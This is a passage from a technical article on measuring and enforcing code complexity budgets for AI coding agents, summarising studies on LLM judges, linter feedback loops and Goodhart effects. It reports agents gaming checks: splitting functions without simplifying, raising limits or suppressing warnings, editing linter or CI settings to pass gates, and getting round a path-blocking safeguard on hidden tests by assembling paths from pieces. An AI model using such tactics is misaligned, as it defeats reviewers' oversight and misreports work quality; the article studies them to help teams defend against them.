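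Judges also change their scores for the wrong reasons. Kadam cites a study by Moon and colleagues in which superficial edits, such as renaming variables or adding comments, changed the scores given by every judge tested, even when the judge wrote tests for the code first. Other studies in the review found that judges' decisions depended on the order of the two answers, and that judges preferred longer explanations of code where developers preferred shorter ones. An agent could therefore raise its score by adding comments that don't help readers.

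A judge does need to react when names really get worse. In *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation*, Simões and Venson (2025) took 12 Java classes (groups of related functions and data) and removed the comments, replaced the names with obscure ones, or rewrote the code to remove known weaknesses. Nine language models scored every version, including the original, from 0 to 100, ten times each. All nine reacted to the edits, and the reasons they gave matched what had changed. Scalabrino's classifier largely agreed with them on the original and the rewritten code, but not on the versions without comments or with obscure names.

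These results suggest the judges' scores reflected meaning that the classifier missed. However, Simões and Venson had no human ratings, so they couldn't check whether the scores changed by the right amount. Repeated runs on the same code also gave different scores in roughly 9% to 15% of cases. A good judge would lower the score when `customerAge` becomes `x7`, but not when it becomes `ageOfCustomer`. Moon's study suggests today's judges aren't reliable when a rename preserves meaning.

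### Whether the scores predict how agents handle code

If code that people find clear were also easier for agents to change, teams would have a second reason to limit complexity. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it is, using CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that reflects the number and severity of known weaknesses, such as deep nesting and duplicated code. Scores of 9 or more count as healthy. Two of the study's four authors, including Borg, work for CodeScene, which sells the score.

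The researchers told six language models from 2025 and the coding agent Claude Code to refactor 5,000 Python solutions to programming contest problems, half of them healthy and half unhealthy. A refactoring failed if the program no longer passed its tests.

| Model | Failures, healthy code | Failures, unhealthy code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 19% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36% | 47% |
| GLM-4 32B | 40% | 50% |
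| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 59% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 54% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 16% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 4% | 5% |

All five medium-sized models at the top of the table broke unhealthy code significantly more often than healthy code. The differences for Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code were small and not significant, but the researchers tested these two on only 1,000 programs, which makes small differences harder to detect. Claude Code's changes were also cautious. In well over half of the cases where the tests still passed, they left the CodeHealth score the same, often because Claude Code had only renamed things and tidied the layout.

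A program's CodeHealth score is a weak predictor of whether a particular refactoring will fail. Simple prediction models trained on CodeHealth, perplexity and line count scored between 0.54 and 0.57 at separating failures from successes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. CodeHealth was the most useful of the three inputs, but the comparison with line count wasn't quite fair because all the programs were between 60 and 120 lines long. Models improved the score of unhealthy code more often, so they probably made bigger changes to it. Bigger changes are more likely to break code, which may explain why refactorings of unhealthy code failed more often.

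Borg and colleagues conclude that companies should start using AI on healthy code, or improve the code first. The data support this advice for teams with weaker models, at least on short contest programs. The case is weaker for strong agents, because erosion in SlopCodeBench had almost no bearing on whether an agent passed the next checkpoint, and models have improved since 2025. A team using a strong agent will have to justify a complexity limit by how it benefits people.

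### Which measure for which purpose

Cognitive complexity together with the number of lines is a sensible choice for flagging the few functions that most need a person's attention. Both are quick to compute and give the same result every time, and code with a high score tends to take longer to understand. A flag should lead to a closer look, since some long functions are simple lists of cases. Cyclomatic complexity is worth keeping if the team also wants to know how many tests a function needs. All three measures will miss functions like `advance`, so reviewers still need a way to flag code that confuses them despite its low score.

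A complexity score can roughly order a few hundred functions, but it shouldn't decide between two versions with similar scores. It is better to ask which version is easier to understand than to score each one separately. A team can ask two colleagues who don't know which version is newer, or an LLM judge. The judge should see each pair in both orders, since its verdict may depend on the order. The team can also make harmless edits, such as replacing one good name with another, and check whether the verdict changes. Before relying on the judge, the team should compare the judge's choices with those of its own developers on a few dozen pairs in the programming language they use.

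No automatic measure can prove that code is clear. The best evidence comes from having someone who didn't write the code show that they understand it, for instance by predicting its output for a given input or saying what would go wrong without a certain line. Asking whether they understood it isn't enough, since Scalabrino's data include 89 mistaken claims of understanding. Kadam recommends checking the automatic measures against human review of a sample, and including at least one measure that the agent isn't working toward, to guard against the Goodhart effect.

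## Setting a complexity budget and enforcing it

A complexity budget is the highest complexity score that a function, a file or a change may have. To set one, a team decides what to score, how high the limit is and what happens to code that already exceeds it. To enforce it, the team has to report the result to the agent in a form it can use, and decide when a violation blocks a change and who may allow an exception. The little evidence available suggests that the message to the agent and the handling of exceptions matter more than the limit itself, although developers argue mostly about the limit.

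### Choosing what to score

Biome, the JavaScript linter ESLint, the Python linter Ruff and SonarSource's multi-language checker SonarQube all apply their complexity limits to single functions. This suits agents, because the report can show the exact place that needs work, and reviewers, who usually read one function at a time. But a file can pass these limits even if it contains 200 short functions that readers can't tell apart.

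Some teams therefore limit files as well. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a small OpenAI team that used Codex, its coding agent, to write an internal product of about a million lines in five months, with no code typed by people. The team's linters limit file size and check naming and logging.

The software engineer Birgitta Böckeler rebuilt an analytics dashboard with agents. In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), she writes that the easiest way to catch typical agent faults is to limit arguments per function, file length, function length and cyclomatic complexity. ESLint's default preset included none of these limits. Astral's Ruff documentation gives starting values for similar limits, such as 5 arguments, 50 statements and 5 levels of nested blocks per function.

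A limit on arguments helps balance the other limits. Böckeler's length limits led the agent to break code into smaller pieces, and much of that refactoring was useful. But parts of the web page ended up with ever longer lists of properties, because values had to pass through a growing chain of small components.

A team can also limit how much complexity a single change adds, for instance to 5 points per function. This catches growth that a fixed limit misses, since a function can go from 2 to 10 in one change without exceeding a limit of 10.

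Tools also disagree about where a function ends. In SonarSource's forum thread *S3776*, named after the cognitive complexity rule, a user complained about a C# function that SonarQube scored at 19. Moving parts of it into local functions, which sit inside another function, lowered the score only to 17. Moving the same parts into separate private functions lowered it to 5 by the user's count, though the code had the same structure. SonarSource staff explained that a local function counts toward the function around it, one nesting level deeper, unless it is marked static. They have since agreed to score all local functions separately. Under the old counting, an agent that tries to lower the score has a reason to write private functions even where local ones would be clearer.

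### Choosing the limit

| Tool | Score | Default limit | On by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biome | cognitive | 15 | no |
| ESLint | cyclomatic | 20 | no |
| Ruff | cyclomatic | 10 | not in early versions |
| SonarQube | cognitive | 15 (25 for C, C++ and Objective-C) | yes, in the built-in profile |

None of these limits comes from a study of readers. SonarSource staff say in the forum thread that the company started with 10, the limit used for cyclomatic complexity, and ran the rule on many open-source projects. That produced too many reports, so they raised the limit until they were comfortable with the results, and settled on 15. The same process led to a limit of 25 for C and related languages. Biome lists SonarSource's JavaScript rule as its source and also uses 15.

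ESLint's default of 20 has a similar history. The rule once had no default, so turning it on without a number had no effect. In the discussion that followed, preserved in Lightrun's *Complexity has no default*, a commenter suggested 20 as an "only stop me if I'm approaching insanity" setting but leaned toward 10 or 15.

Ruff's complexity limit of 10 goes back to McCabe. Astral's *complex-structure (C901)* notes that the rule derives from an older tool, mccabe, whose documentation uses 10 in its example and cites McCabe. The older tool does nothing until the user sets a limit, whereas an early description of Ruff gives 10 as the default.

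SonarSource and ESLint's commenter wanted a limit that human developers would tolerate. This reason for a high limit is weaker when an agent does the refactoring, because an agent doesn't get tired of it. But the reviewer still has to read every rewrite, so a very low limit adds review work.

The defaults aren't comparable with each other either. The 21-point function that Biome rejects passes in ESLint and Ruff. A flat list of 25 cases passes in Biome but fails in the other two, because its cognitive complexity is 1 and its cyclomatic complexity is above 20. ESLint's *complexity* describes a "modified" variant that counts such a list as a single decision, which avoids most of these false alarms. ESLint also counts shorthand such as `?.` as a branch, so a one-line function that returns `a?.b?.c`, which reads each part only if the part before it exists, scores 3.

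A team can run the tool on its own code, sort the functions by score and read the top of the list, as SonarSource did for open source. A workable limit flags functions that most of the team agrees are hard to follow, and few enough that someone will look at them. If the team can't find a sensible limit, ESLint's documentation recommends leaving the rule off.

Mark Seemann, a programmer who recommends a limit of 7, argued on ploeh blog in 2020 that having a limit matters more than the exact number. He uses 7 to represent the idea that short-term memory holds only a few things at once, and writes that a limit of 10 would also make a difference. Little research covers functions near the usual limits, so a cyclomatic limit of 10 or a cognitive limit of 15 is a reasonable start for new code. Reviewers can lower the limit if the refactorings it triggers help them.

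### Old code and the last small addition

Applied to an existing program, a new limit may flag hundreds of functions at once. An agent that tries to fix them all will produce a huge change that nobody can review, so the usual solution is to freeze the old code. complexipy, which scores the cognitive complexity of Python code, can save a snapshot of every function above the limit and then block only new problems. With a limit of 15, it works like this:

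| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A new function scores 18 | fails |
| A function in the snapshot goes from 40 to 41 | fails |
| A function in the snapshot stays at 40 after an edit | passes |
| A function in the snapshot drops from 40 to 14 | passes, and complexipy removes it from the snapshot |
| Another function goes from 4 to 15 | passes |

Once the function drops to 14, it has to stay at 15 or below like any other, so old code can only improve. The last row needs a separate limit on growth.

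In *Avoid “straw that broke the camels back” lint rules*, Jordan Eldredge objects to limits of this kind altogether, because such a rule usually fires long after the real problem began. Five people may each add two conditions to a function, and a sixth who adds one gets the error. That person often isn't the right one to fix the design. The score is also a symptom, and a quick fix may lower it without solving the underlying problem. Eldredge would use scores to find trouble spots and have people work out the cause and plan a repair.

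Agents partly weaken this objection, because the sixth author no longer has to spend an afternoon cleaning up other people's code. But the refactoring still lands in the same change as the one-line fix, and the reviewer has to check both. Asking the agent to refactor first, in a separate change, lets the reviewer check each on its own.

Seemann argues that code decays because each addition looks small, and nobody notices a function's complexity passing 7, 10 or 15 until everyone finds it unreadable. Even an arbitrary limit makes someone look at the code at a fixed point. Seemann expects teams to exceed the limit when there is good reason, and then to bring the function back under it, since a function already over the limit triggers no further alarms. A snapshot fixes this by triggering an alarm at every increase.

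A snapshot can also make Eldredge's problem worse. An urgent fix that adds one condition to a function with a recorded score of 40 fails the check, even though earlier authors added the other 40 points. A team can let the agent raise the recorded score by a point or two if it gives a reason. Another option is doc901, which requires a docstring, a description written inside the code, for any Python function with a cyclomatic complexity of 5 or more. Whoever makes the last small addition then has to write an explanation instead of redesigning the function, though an agent can write a useless docstring as quickly as a good one.

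### Feedback during the work

Agents can receive complexity scores long before anyone proposes a merge. Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026), in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, tested whether this helps. After each turn (one round of work between calls to the model) in which an agent changed code, a tool scored the functions it had just changed. Each agent then worked under one of five conditions:

1. No message.
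2. A reminder with general advice and no scores.
3. The reminder plus a complexity report, which listed the changed functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 6 and asked the agent to bring them down to 6 or lower.
4. The reminder plus a coverage report, which listed changed functions with lines that the agent's own tests never ran.
5. The reminder plus both reports.

The reminder instructed the agent to reread each changed function, simplify nesting, move coherent tasks into clearly named helper functions and test the error cases. It also told the agent to avoid pointless one-line helpers and put correctness first.

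Chapados and colleagues tested four models on three Python benchmarks. Anyone can download GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, while GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 are proprietary. In Commit0, agents rebuild 25 software libraries from their specifications. In SWE-EVO, they update existing projects to their next release, with 35 updates from six projects. The researchers also used 35 of the 36 problems in SlopCodeBench. They measured the percentage of hidden tests that the code passed and its erosion, the share of a program's complexity in functions with a complexity above 10.

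The table shows erosion on the first two benchmarks, with 95% intervals in brackets. If an interval includes 0, the data are compatible with no effect.

| Benchmark and model | Effect of the reminder alone | Erosion with the reminder | Further effect of the complexity report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0, DeepSeek | −0.002 [−0.019, +0.015] | 0.251 | −0.123 [−0.185, −0.061] |
| Commit0, GLM | −0.021 [−0.056, +0.014] | 0.231 | −0.120 [−0.177, −0.064] |
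| Commit0, Haiku | −0.078 [−0.121, −0.035] | 0.122 | −0.070 [−0.108, −0.031] |
| Commit0, Luna | −0.036 [−0.056, −0.015] | 0.311 | −0.266 [−0.346, −0.186] |
| SlopCodeBench, DeepSeek | −0.202 [−0.242, −0.162] | 0.430 | −0.428 [−0.483, −0.372] |
| SlopCodeBench, GLM | −0.180 [−0.210, −0.149] | 0.530 | −0.529 [−0.573, −0.485] |
| SlopCodeBench, Haiku | −0.383 [−0.430, −0.335] | 0.046 | −0.045 [−0.066, −0.025] |
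| SlopCodeBench, Luna | −0.133 [−0.160, −0.106] | 0.696 | −0.692 [−0.733, −0.652] |

The complexity report removed about half of the remaining erosion on Commit0 for three models and 86% for Luna. On SlopCodeBench, it removed nearly all the remaining erosion, which stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint. Part of the reduction came from agents splitting functions, which moves branches without removing them.

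For Haiku on SlopCodeBench, the reminder alone cut erosion from roughly 0.43 to 0.046, and adding the scores helped only a little more. A team with a model like this could run the measuring tool only at the merge gate. The other three models still had erosion of 0.43 to 0.70 after the reminder, so they needed the scores too. No arm stated the limit of 6 without also measuring the code, so the experiment can't show whether stating a limit would have been enough.

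The effect nearly disappeared on SWE-EVO. The projects started with an average erosion of 0.33, and the complexity report lowered it by 0.0037 [0.0024, 0.0050] more than the reminder did. The interval excluded 0 for only two of the four models. Agents changed a small part of each project and received reports only about the functions they touched. Such feedback is unlikely to change an old program's overall score much.

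Correctness changed little. The table shows differences from the reminder alone, in percentage points, averaged across the four models. Chapados and colleagues decided to average the models after seeing the first results.

| Benchmark | Complexity report | Both reports |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | +1.0 [−2.0, +4.0] | +3.1 [−0.1, +6.3] |
| SlopCodeBench | +0.3 [−1.2, +1.8] | −1.7 [−3.6, +0.1] |
| SWE-EVO | +1.2 (every model's interval includes 0) | +2.7 [−0.2, +5.6] |

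The paper's abstract states that complexity feedback lowers erosion without affecting correctness, but correctness on SlopCodeBench may drop slightly when agents get both reports. A statistical model of individual test results gave an odds ratio of 0.82 [0.70, 0.96], which would lower a 75% chance of passing a test to about 71%. Some runs produced no usable result. The average loss grew to 4.0 points when the researchers counted those runs as zero and to 2.3 points when they gave them an unfavorable value, and neither interval included 0.

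There was no sign of this drawback when agents got only the complexity report. The coverage reports may have caused it, or the combined message may have given agents too much to do at once. Agents also brought fewer functions under the complexity limit when they got both reports. On Commit0, DeepSeek brought 46% of flagged functions under the limit with the complexity report alone and 23% with both. On SlopCodeBench, coverage reports alone raised erosion by 0.057 on average.

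The apparent gains elsewhere are no more certain than the loss. On Commit0, the gain from both reports shrank to 0.1 points when the researchers added more runs and excluded programs that the hidden tests couldn't run at all. These results favor sending only the complexity report if a team just wants to limit complexity. The reminder and reports together made up at most about 1% of processed text, but rerunning the tests for coverage on SlopCodeBench took 33% to 44% as long as the model's own work.

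### Wording the message

A linter's standard message is written for a reader who already knows what to do. ESLint's message gives the function's name, its score and the maximum. Biome's adds a request to refactor. The C and C++ checker clang-tidy is more helpful because, according to LLVM's *readability-function-cognitive-complexity*, it also reports by default every loop, condition or other piece of code that adds to the score.

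Lopopolo's team writes its own error messages so that repair instructions go directly into the agent's context, the text the model works from. Böckeler did the same with ESLint. In her message about vaguely typed values, she explains why types help, warns against cluttering the code with needless ones and asks the agent to judge whether to add one. If the agent decides against a type, it has to suppress the warning and state a reason.

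Her experience with complexity suggests that this guidance makes a difference. The agent often raised the complexity limit instead of simplifying the function, which it did for no other rule, yet it proposed good refactorings when she pressed it. She later discovered that complexity was the only rule she had written no guidance for, so the agent had no instruction to treat raising a limit as a rare exception. This is one developer's account of one application, but it does compare rules that had guidance with one that didn't.

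A message that puts these practices together might read:

```text
billing/invoice.py, line 88: build_invoice
Cyclomatic complexity 17, limit 10. Before this change: 9.
Largest increase: the nested conditions in lines 102 to 121.
Try returning early for invalid orders, or looking up the tax
rate in a table. Extract a helper only if it does one job that
you can name. Keep the behavior and run the billing tests.
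If the function is clearer as it is, raise its limit to 17 and
write the reason next to it. This should be rare.
```

The agent can see from the earlier score that its own change caused the problem. The line numbers show where to start, and the suggestions are alternatives to splitting the function. The sentence about helpers matters because splitting is the easiest way to lower the score. The exception has a fixed form, which makes it easy for a reviewer to find. Nobody has tested the parts of such messages separately. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* used the same general advice in every message, so its experiment can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of sending any message.

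Each time Böckeler turned on another set of rules, she found new supposed issues, some important and some irrelevant. She worries that too much feedback could push an agent into a spiral of over-engineered refactorings, so it is safer to add rules one at a time and watch what the agent does with each.

The rules belong in the tool, not in the instructions that an agent reads before each task. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) confirmed 58 cases in which such an instruction file spelled out style rules that a linter or formatter could enforce. One Google project listed indentation, line length and naming conventions, though its maintainers later rewrote the file. Lopopolo's team gave up on a single large instruction file because it crowded out the task, went out of date, and marked everything as important, so nothing stood out. The team now keeps a file of about 100 lines that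 points to other documents, and turns a written rule into a check when the documentation isn't enough.

### Blocking the merge

Agents that get feedback while they work still leave violations. Even with complexity reports, DeepSeek left more than half of the flagged functions on Commit0 over the limit. A merge gate catches the remaining violations, including those from people and agents whose sessions never ran the check.

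Early checks are still worth having because they save a round of review. In *Stop burning tokens on code review*, the developer Swizec Teller describes custom linters that run when an agent tries to commit its work. The slowest takes 27 seconds, while AI reviewers took 10 to 30 minutes to post comments, and one of them cost his team about $1,000 a week. The linters' messages always use the same words for the same issue, so people can skim them. But a commit check runs on the author's machine, and Git lets anyone skip it. Böckeler therefore runs the same checks again in continuous integration, where the result doesn't depend on the agent's setup.

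The severity setting determines whether a violation blocks anything. Biome's default, "information", doesn't block, and neither does a warning in many setups. Blocking suits the clear cases, which are new functions over the limit and old ones that got worse. Other findings, such as an old function that is still over the limit but no worse, are better sent to whoever plans the next cleanup. Eldredge recommends something close to this for all findings.

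Lopopolo's team takes the opposite approach and keeps blocking gates to a minimum. Its agents produce changes much faster than people can attend to them, so delaying a change does more harm than correcting it later. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". Now agents regularly scan the code for deviations from the team's rules and propose small repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

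Lopopolo says this would be irresponsible for a team that produces less code, and that nobody knows yet how such a program holds together over years. Lopopolo's team also accepts code that people find unattractive, as long as it is correct, maintainable and legible to future agents. If people will have to read the code, the violations that reach the shared program in the meantime matter more, and the case for a gate is stronger.

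### Exceptions and evasion

Some functions are clearest above the limit, so every gate must allow exceptions. The safest exceptions are narrow, include a reason and stop applying if the function becomes more complex. Böckeler allowed her agent to raise a limit slightly where refactoring was unnecessary or impossible, so the rule fires again if the function keeps growing. If an agent instead uses a comment to suppress the rule for a function with a complexity of 17, the function can reach 60 without another report.

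Suppression comments also differ in how much they hide. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that decides whether a SonarQube warning is justified, then fixes the code or suppresses the warning. In Java, it can add `//NOSONAR`, which silences every warning on that line, or use a second method that can cover a whole class. The developers told the agent to prefer the first, because a wider suppression can hide several warnings and even problems in code added later. But using `//NOSONAR` to suppress a complexity warning still hides any other warning on the line where SonarQube reports it.

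Böckeler found the exceptions a good place to start a code review. They show where the agent chose not to comply, and most leave a visible trace in the change:

| Trace | What a reviewer should check |
|---|---|
| A new suppression comment | Does it name one rule and one function, and does the stated reason fit this code? |
| A higher limit | Does it apply to one function or to the whole project? Is it just above the current score? |
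| A new entry or a higher score in a snapshot file | Did someone agree to the increase, or did the agent regenerate the file? |
| An edited linter configuration | Did a rule go from error to warning, or did a folder join the list of ignored files? |
| An edited continuous integration file | Does the check still run, and can it still block? complexipy, for example, has an option that skips its snapshot check. |

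A useful reason for breaking the rule is one a reviewer can verify, such as "One case per country code, in the order of the official list." "Complex logic" doesn't justify an exception, because it describes every function that breaks the rule.

The last three traces are the most serious, because an agent that can edit the settings can pass any gate. A person should approve every change to those files, and the gate can use the settings from the shared code instead of those in the proposed change. Telling the agent not to edit the files is weaker protection. Chapados and colleagues saw a similar weakness when they tried to keep agents away from hidden tests and finished code on the Commit0 benchmark. Their first safeguard blocked commands that contained certain words from file paths, and agents routinely got around it by assembling the paths from pieces. On the other two benchmarks, they used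 isolation enforced by the operating system, which blocked every attempt.

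## Checking that code which passes is clearer

A merge gate confirms only that a change scores within the limit. The linter reports the same pass whether the agent simplified the code or found an edit that lowers the score without making the code easier to read. Researchers who examined improved scores found that agents had often achieved much of the gain by rearranging code, or by clearing warnings from the same tool that measured the gain.

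### How a score stops tracking clarity

The evidence for complexity scores, such as the correlation with reading time that Muñoz Barón and colleagues found, comes from code that wasn't written to lower those scores. In such code, a low score usually has a cause that also helps readers, such as a simple task or a good design. An agent that has to get below a limit will accept any edit that lowers the score, and improving the design is rarely the easiest one. Because of this Goodhart effect, the correlation may be much weaker in the agent's code, even if the agent doesn't intend to cheat.

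Some edits only stop the tool from counting a decision. An `if` that adds a fee of 5 for parcels over 10 kilograms counts as one decision. The line `fee = 5 * (weight > 10)` has the same effect, because Python treats "true" as 1 and "false" as 0 in arithmetic, but it counts as none. The score drops by a point, and a reader who doesn't know the trick has to work out what the line does.

*LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (Archibald and Thijssen, 2026) describes an agent whose code became less readable as its score rose. The agent was cleaning up the output of a decompiler, a tool that turns a compiled program back into source code, usually with meaningless names such as `local_48`. After each round, a program compiled the agent's code and scored, from 0 to 1, how closely its control flow matched the original program's. Within a few rounds, scores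 rose from 0.5–0.7 to 0.85–0.95. But the easiest way to match the original was to change as little as possible, so the agent kept the decompiler's names, and functions that had been fairly readable turned back into low-level code.

### Splitting a function without simplifying it

Complexity limits can lead to a less obvious version of the same problem. Suppose an agent must reduce every function in the earlier example program, whose erosion was 0.8, to a complexity of at most 6. It moves the 23 decision points of the large 100-line function into five helpers of 20 lines each, with complexities of 6, 6, 6, 6 and 4. The original function keeps only the five calls and has a complexity of 1.

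| | Before the split | After the split |
|---|---|---|
| Highest complexity in the program | 24 | 6 |
| Decision points in this part of the program | 23 | 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 3 = 23 |
| Mass of this part | 24 × √100 = 240 | about 128 |
| Erosion of the program | 0.8 | 0 |

The program still makes every decision it made before, but its erosion score is now perfect. Even its mass has nearly halved, because those decisions are now in shorter functions.

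Whether the split helps a reader depends on where the agent cut. If the function processes a customer's order, it might now look like this:

```python
def handle_order(order):
    check_address(order)
    price = add_up_items(order)
    discount = find_discount(order.customer, price)
    shipping = shipping_cost(order)
    return write_receipt(order, price - discount, shipping)
```

Or it might look like this:

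```python
def handle_order(order):
    state = {}
    step_one(order, state)
    step_two(order, state)
    step_three(order, state)
    step_four(order, state)
    return step_five(order, state)
```

Both versions can get the same complexity score. In the first version, someone who wants to know why a customer paid too much for shipping can read only `shipping_cost`, because the function needs only the order and returns a result. In the second version, every step can read and change `state`, so the fourth step may depend on something the second one wrote. The reader has to go through the steps in order, as in the original function, while also jumping between five places.

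Splitting a function tends to help when each piece does a job that its name describes, takes few inputs and returns a result, because readers can then skip the piece and tests can run it separately. Splitting tends to scatter the logic when the pieces share changing data or work only in one order. It can also add decisions, because a `return` in a helper ends only the helper. In the original function, a single `return` could end the whole process when the address was invalid, but after the split the caller may need a new check on the helper's result.

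Archibald and Thijssen tried to make their score harder to game by combining several measures. The new score averages three parts: how predictable the code is to a small language model, how many linter violations it has per line, and how simple its structure is. It drops to a tenth if the compiled code no longer resembles the original program. The formula for the structural part, in which each fraction counts as at most 1, is:

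simplicity = 1 − (0.5 × complexity ÷ 20 + 0.3 × nesting depth ÷ 8 + 0.2 × lines ÷ 200)

If the 100-line function has four levels of nesting, its simplicity is 1 − (0.5 + 0.15 + 0.1) = 0.25, which is in the range the paper labels hard to understand. A helper with a complexity of 6, two levels of nesting and 20 lines gets 1 − (0.15 + 0.075 + 0.02) ≈ 0.76, which counts as simple and well structured. `step_two` would get the same 0.76 as `check_address`, although the paper describes the simplicity score as difficult to game because lowering complexity takes real refactoring.

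In a test on 210 small C programs, the combined score rose by 0.42 on average. However, the same score guided the agent, so the increase shows only that the agent could raise it. Archibald and Thijssen acknowledge this and say that testing with human readers is a priority for later work.

### What happens when the pieces go back together

Chapados and colleagues, whose complexity reports sharply lowered erosion on two benchmarks, checked how much of the drop came from splitting functions. They recalculated erosion as if every function called from only one place were part of its caller, then again compared the agents that had received complexity reports with those that had received only the general reminder. They also counted the branches in each program, because splitting a function can't remove a branch.

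The table compares the complexity report with the reminder alone.

| Benchmark and model | Change in erosion | Change after merging | Share left | Change in number of branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0, DeepSeek | −0.134 | −0.023 | 17% | +1% |
| Commit0, GLM | −0.124 | −0.029 | 23% | 0% |
| Commit0, Haiku | −0.065 | −0.011 | 17% | +4% |
| Commit0, Luna | −0.268 | −0.075 | 28% | −16% |
| SlopCodeBench, DeepSeek | −0.424 | −0.044 | 10% | −16% |
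| SlopCodeBench, GLM | −0.527 | −0.076 | 14% | −16% |
| SlopCodeBench, Haiku | −0.043 | −0.029 | 67% | −4% |
| SlopCodeBench, Luna | −0.692 | −0.063 | 9% | −14% |

In most rows, 70% to 90% of the improvement disappears. For GLM and Haiku on Commit0, the remaining improvement is too small to distinguish from zero. Haiku on SlopCodeBench is the exception, but the reminder alone had already removed most of its erosion there, so it had little to gain. When agents also received coverage reports, 3% to 46% of the improvement remained on Commit0.

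Branch counts are more encouraging on SlopCodeBench, where three of the models wrote programs with about a sixth fewer branches. Those programs could have fewer branches because they do less, but agents given the complexity report passed about as many hidden tests as those given the reminder, so real simplification is more likely. On Commit0, DeepSeek and GLM wrote about as many branches as before but spread them over more functions.

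That 80% of the improvement may still have had some value. Merging removes well-named helpers as well as ones like `step_two`, and it also merges helpers that a library's original developers wrote, which changes the comparison group too. Chapados and colleagues therefore call it a sensitivity check and don't claim to have isolated the effect of splitting. Merging also leaves any helper with two callers in place, even a bad one. The researchers reviewed the 20 largest reductions from the DeepSeek and GLM runs by hand and found that 17 had divided the code into named concepts that could be tested separately. This is a good sign, but those 20 aren't a random sample, and nobody timed people reading the code.

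The researchers also used measures that weren't reported to the agents. On SlopCodeBench, verbosity fell for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna, which supports the idea that the code improved in ways the agents weren't aiming for. The benchmark's erosion score fell for all four models, but this adds little evidence because the score's formula is nearly the same as the one the researchers already used.

### Comparing feedback with simply trying again

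A linter loop uses several model calls where a single attempt uses one, and some of its benefit may come just from the extra calls. Kadam's October 2026 preprint, whose review of 628 studies supplied several findings in earlier sections, also tests this directly. It has a single author, and a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, first screened the studies and extracted their data for Kadam to review. An engineer who recoded a sample without seeing the model's answers agreed with it on 91.4% of the decisions based on titles and abstracts, but on only 79.1% of the judgments about whether a technique had raised or lowered quality, so the review's totals are approximate.

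The Goodhart effect is easy to miss partly because only 70 of the 628 studies measured any quality other than the one their technique targeted. Among 124 studies of loops that feed a tool's reports back to the model, 12 did. Where researchers looked further, they found deleted code with a perfect maintainability score, fixes that satisfied a security scanner but not human reviewers, and stored results that beat a timing test. Training that rewarded only quality has taught models to write empty programs. In another study, a static analysis gate raised the rate of hidden damage from 12.5% to 20.8% because its rules didn't detect when the model removed protective checks.

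Kadam's own experiment gave each technique the same number of model calls. In the linter loop, the model received up to three findings per round from tools that check Python code for style and security problems. The loop kept a revision only if it passed the visible tests and reduced the number of findings. The baseline, best-of-*n*, requested *n* separate solutions, discarded those that failed the visible tests and kept the one with the fewest weighted findings. The table compares the results of four calls with those of a single attempt. SonarQube counted the maintainability issues per 1,000 lines, and a language model rated readability and maintainability from 1 to 5.

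| Model | Issues: one attempt | Issues: best of four | Issues: linter loop | Judge: one attempt | Judge: best of four | Judge: linter loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 15.3 | 7.8 | 4.30 | 4.73 | 4.53 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.2 | 21.8 | 11.3 | 3.55 | 3.92 | 3.75 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.5 | 19.2 | 10.2 | 3.74 | 4.48 | 3.94 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 28.9 | 20.7 | 10.8 | 3.96 | 4.27 | 3.84 |

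On every model, the linter loop left about half as many issues as best-of-four, which used the same number of calls on fresh attempts, but the judge preferred the best-of-four code. The issue count isn't an independent measure here, because SonarQube also takes in reports from the tools that drove the loop. Cognitive complexity, which the loop didn't target, was clearly higher than with best-of-four for Opus, clearly lower for gpt-oss, and about the same for the other two. The judge still preferred the loop's code to a single attempt on three of the four models.

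Other techniques also lost their advantage when compared with best-of-*n*. Asking the model to critique its own code left fewer issues than a single attempt, but 4 to 5 more per 1,000 lines than best-of-four. Of 66 published techniques tested on Gemma 4 31B, 51 did better than a single attempt on their own goal, but only one clearly beat best-of-*n*, about as many as chance would produce. A team that uses four rounds of linter feedback should compare the result with four fresh attempts. Best-of-*n* has a milder form of the same weakness, since it also chooses by linter findings. With more samples, the Gemma models' chosen solutions had fewer issues but failed more hidden tests on HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems.

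Correctness also fell in some of the linter loops, although the visible tests had passed. On HumanEval+, the share of problems solved was 5 to 10 percentage points lower than with a single attempt for three of the four models. Models may have seen those problems in training, and newer contest problems showed no clear difference. But on DeepSWE, a set of tasks in real repositories, Opus fell from 75.2% with a single run to 66.2% with linter feedback between runs. The other three models showed no clear change.

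Kadam also rated 440 of the outputs by hand from 1 to 5. Code with more maintainability issues generally got lower ratings (a correlation of −0.81), and the ratings correlated with the judge's scores at 0.79. Both relationships are much stronger than the benchmark results for LLM judges described earlier. A second engineer, who didn't know the ratings or the automatic scores, rated 383 of the same outputs, and those ratings correlated with Kadam's at only 0.66. Kadam's ratings thus matched the issue count better than they matched the second engineer's ratings, perhaps because Kadam emphasizes the same faults that the linter rules check for.

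A correlation of −0.81 between issue count and rating doesn't rule out a Goodhart effect, because it describes the outputs of all techniques together. The linter loop halved the number of issues, which should have led to clearly better ratings if the relationship had held. Instead, raters scored its code 0.14 points lower than best-of-four on average, which is within the margin of error of 0.26.

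### Reading code before and after a rewrite

Ratings are opinions, but *GazeCopilot* (Elfares, Çalıklı and Khamis, 2025) tested comprehension before and after GitHub Copilot rewrote the code. In the study, 25 developers read three Java snippets that the researchers had deliberately made messy, with poor names, duplicated code and deep nesting. The snippets had cognitive complexities of 50, 36 and 40. For each snippet, the developers said what the code would output and explained what it did, then answered the same two questions about Copilot's version.

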